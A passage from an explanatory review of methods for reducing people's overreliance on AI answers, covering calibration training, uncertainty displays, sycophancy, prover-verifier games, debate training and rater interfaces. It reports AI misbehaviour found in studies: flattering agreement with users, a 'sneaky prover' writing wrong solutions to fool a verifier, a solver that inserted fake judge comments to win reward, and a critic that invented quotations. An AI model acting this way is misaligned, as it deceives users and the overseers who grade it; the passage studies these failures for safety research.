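3. The researchers rank the results. The best are a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong one that it rejects. A right answer that it rejects is worse, and a wrong answer that it accepts is worst of all.
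4. They train the speaker to produce responses like the better-ranked ones.

This ranking treats overreliance as worse than under-reliance. Removing the answer matters because the listener might otherwise use its own knowledge, which a user who needs help may not have.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then measured reliance directly by asking people to accept or reject a model's answers to 100 trivia questions. People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones. The test had only a handful of annotators, but a remedy for overreliance should achieve this result.

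In the invented example from the first section, a warning reduced right decisions from 84 to 80 out of 100. If training instead cut the acceptance of wrong advice by 47% and changed nothing else, users would make about 90 right decisions, and d′ would rise from 1.4 to 2.1. The gain would be smaller on open trivia questions, because users who reject a wrong answer still have to find the right one.

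The trained model expressed more doubt when it was uncertain and more often declined to answer. It also used a more authoritative tone and gave more detail when it was right. People could use both kinds of cue without opening a source or reading an explanation.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a large experiment that varied how an interface displayed uncertainty but kept the model the same. When the display marked uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words), people agreed with the AI more often but showed no sign of detecting its errors better. When it marked uncertainty for relations within an answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They did not agree with the AI more often, but they reported relying on it more, including on its expressions of uncertainty.

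A model's expressions of doubt could have the same effect if people treat their absence as proof that an answer is safe. That would be reasonable with a well-calibrated model, but risky with one that is often wrong without expressing doubt. How well these expressions work also depends on the listener. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained their speakers against a single listener model, and Rathi and colleagues' results suggest wording that works for English speakers may not work in Japanese.

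### Reducing flattery

Sycophantic models tell users they are right when they aren't, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF can increase this tendency. Sycophancy is particularly harmful in interfaces that ask people for their own answer first, because a model that sees this answer may agree with it.

Suppose someone gets 70 of 100 two-option questions right alone, and a model is right 80% of the time whether or not the person is. The model's answer will differ from 24 of the person's 30 wrong answers and 14 of their 70 right ones. At the switching rates in Berger and colleagues' pooled data (34% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong), the person would correct about eight mistakes and make about three new ones, a net gain of about five. If the model switched to the person's answer in half of the disagreements, the gain would halve.

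In this example, the honest model leads the person to abandon more right answers than the flattering one (about three compared with 1.4). A researcher who counted only these switches would conclude that removing flattery had increased overreliance. A fuller count also includes the wrong answers that the model endorsed, which rise from six with the honest model to 18 with the flattering one.

A developer could reward a model for giving the same answer whatever opinion the user expresses. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest changing how developers collect ratings, so that raters don't favour unwarranted certainty. Some evidence suggests that training can reduce a model's tendency to agree. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a judge, sided with a consultant 72% of the time, although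 the consultant was right only half the time. After they trained it on human judgements from earlier debate experiments, it was more accurate and better calibrated. But this result concerns an AI judge, and none of the studies described here tests whether people accept fewer wrong answers from a model trained to flatter less.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker checker can verify

A model could also learn to write solutions that people can check, which would give users something closer to a verifiable explanation. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may need separate training. Rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems raised its accuracy but made its solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate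 at judging them.

The researchers then trained models in a game with three roles:

- A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- A helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- A sneaky prover earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince it.

After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest attempts to fool the verifier. In theory, the game ends with a verifier that accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every incorrect solution that any prover can write, but real models only approximate this. In one set of runs, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

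Although the verifier was a program, the benefits carried over to people. As training progressed, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. Contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, though these results come from a pilot study with design flaws.

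This is evidence about how well people detect errors, which is close to discrimination. It doesn't fully test reliance, because the contractors only judged the solutions and had no decision of their own to make. The method also needs training problems with known answers, so it's hard to apply to a question such as whether a start-up deserves funding.

According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the model that Kirchner and colleagues trained to be easy to check was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Someone who accepted every answer would therefore be right 20 percentage points less often with the easy-to-check model. To reach 80% with it, someone who accepted all its right answers would also have to catch and correct half of its wrong ones.

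Kim and Lee avoid this loss by splitting the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, and earns rewards only if it keeps the same final answer. In their experiment, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both jobs reached only 22.3%. The translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but the researchers didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

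Kirchner and colleagues had also suggested separating a model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is right. With a translator, a developer can train the text that users see without rewarding or penalising the solver for how its reasoning looks. But the translated solution may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, so it helps users check the answer but not find out how the model reached it.

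### Training through debate

Irving and colleagues intended debate to be used for training. The hope is that a model will learn to give better answers because an opponent can expose its mistakes to the judge who decides its reward.

Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate copies of itself about short stories that the judge could not read. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. Training made the judge four percentage points more accurate, although the debaters never learned which answer was right. Training a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement.

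The judge was the version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human judgements, which makes it a better stand-in for a human judge than an ordinary model, though still an imperfect one. Showing it independently written arguments for both answers closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Much of debate's advantage may therefore come from the judge seeing both sides rather than from the rebuttals.

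These debaters defended answers the researchers had assigned them, so they learned to argue but did not learn to choose the right answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an experiment closer to how a developer might train an assistant. One model played both a solver, which wrote its own solution to a mathematics problem, and a critic, which attacked that solution. A weaker AI judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

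Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge approved more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. With a critic, the solver's accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
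|---|---|
| AI judge | 72.6% |
| AI judge, after a critic's attack | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

The stability may matter more than the two points, because developers without right answers to check against can't tell when a model's accuracy has started to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic learned less desirable habits. In most runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Unlike the critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, it objects to nearly every solution, right or wrong, which makes its objections much less useful to a user.

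In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge tended to favour. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver. The team thinks critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. It also cites a similar experiment in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic misled the judge with spurious criticisms. A developer might therefore release the trained solver but should be wary of offering the trained critic as a second opinion.

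None of these experiments measured how people rely on the trained models. The results also may not carry over to human judges, since debate helped people more consistently than it helped AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues. Even users who accepted every answer would benefit a little from the gain in accuracy, because they would accept 25.3 wrong answers in every 100 instead of 27.4, or about 8% fewer. But this benefit would be cancelled if the remaining errors became more convincing and users went from accepting 60% of wrong answers to accepting 65%.

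### Comparing the two approaches

None of the experiments described here compares a retrained model with a better interface on the same task. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared models, while *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared displays. The LACIE result looks better than most results for decision-time interventions, but it comes from a tiny sample of participants answering easy-to-score trivia questions. Ranking the two approaches by the size of their published effects would be a mistake.

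A direct test would need four groups, with the original and retrained models each tested with a plain interface and with a decision-time intervention. Researchers would record how often people in each group accepted right and wrong advice. The group with both the retrained model and the intervention would be the most informative, because the two approaches might duplicate each other. If a model already expresses doubt about its weakest answers, making people pause on every answer may only slow them down.

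Without such a test, any comparison must be based on how the methods work. Training requires the least effort from users. A 30-second delay adds the same time to every decision, whereas a phrase such as "I'm not sure" takes a moment to read. Checkable solutions fall in between because someone still has to check them.

Training is also more likely to reach people who ignore explanations, as many participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment did. A more accurate model helps these people without their noticing. Expressions of doubt appear in the answer itself, so most users will see them, though they may not act on them.

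The main advantage of decision-time interventions is that they don't require retraining the model. A hospital that buys an AI system can change its own screens and procedures but usually can't retrain the model. Retraining is more feasible when a model's weights are public. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues needed at most 250 training steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Companies sometimes let customers train a model through an online service, as OpenAI did for Arnesen and colleagues. But training for calibration or checkability also requires questions with known answers, and many organisations don't have enough of these in their own field.

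Decision-time interventions take time, annoy some users and often make people reject good advice. Training can make a model less accurate, as it did in the prover-verifier game, or so hesitant that people ignore its correct answers. Training is also harder to undo than switching off an unhelpful warning, because a developer who discovers that a model has learned to mislead people has to retrain or replace it.

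Both approaches are weakest when a model is wrong and nothing in its own processing indicates the error. Calibration training can't make the model express doubt in these cases, and it may even make the errors worse by teaching the model to sound authoritative when it is confident. A critic that shares the solver's weights, as in the Google DeepMind debate experiment, may also share its misconceptions.

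Most decision-time interventions do no better here. A written rationale will usually support the wrong answer, and a second model trained on the same data will often repeat it. Information that doesn't depend on the model's confidence can help, such as an accurate source or a test result. A checkable solution can also help, because a reader can find a faulty step however confident the model is. For such errors, training the model to make its work checkable is more promising than training it to state its confidence.

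### Training users

Training people is a third option, and it doesn't require access to the model or an intervention at every decision. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest teaching people how AI systems work, correcting misconceptions about the systems' explanations and publishing simple summaries of how well the systems perform at particular tasks. Such summaries could help because people struggle to predict from a model's success at one task whether it will fail at another.

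General warnings seem less promising. The lawyer in the first section had trained colleagues to use AI but still filed invented citations, and people whom Poonsiriwong and colleagues taught about manipulation beforehand did not resist it significantly better. Practice with feedback has more support. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' book-review task apparently learned to discount the AI's obvious mistakes. But what people learn about one model may be out of date after the next release, and Ibrahim and colleagues expect education to achieve less if AI systems continue to encourage overreliance.

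### Helping the people who rate answers

Decision-time interventions are also relevant to training, because raters' judgments are used to train models. A rater who accepts a convincing wrong answer makes the same mistake as an ordinary user, but the rater's mistake becomes part of the model's reward and can affect everyone who uses the model. Some raters are ordinary users. One of the rewards that Wen and colleagues tested came from the preferences of people who compared chatbots on a public website.

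An interface that helps raters tell right answers from wrong ones could therefore reduce overreliance among people who never see it. In the approval formula, a model's incentive to be right depends on a − o, the rate at which raters accept right answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. A warning that makes raters more suspicious and lowers both rates by ten points leaves this incentive unchanged.

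Some interventions that suit users poorly may suit raters well. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, by 21 percentage points with a single consultant and by 40 after a debate. Debate is a poor choice for someone using a mostly accurate assistant, but with raters it would nearly double the reward that the model gains from each extra point of accuracy.

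The time that debate takes is also easier to justify in training. Eleven minutes is far too long for a routine question, but a developer pays for a rating once and can use it to improve many later answers. However, the doubling depends on the debaters arguing as they did in that experiment. Once a developer trains them against the same raters, they may find arguments that persuade those raters for reasons unrelated to the truth, as the critics did with AI judges.
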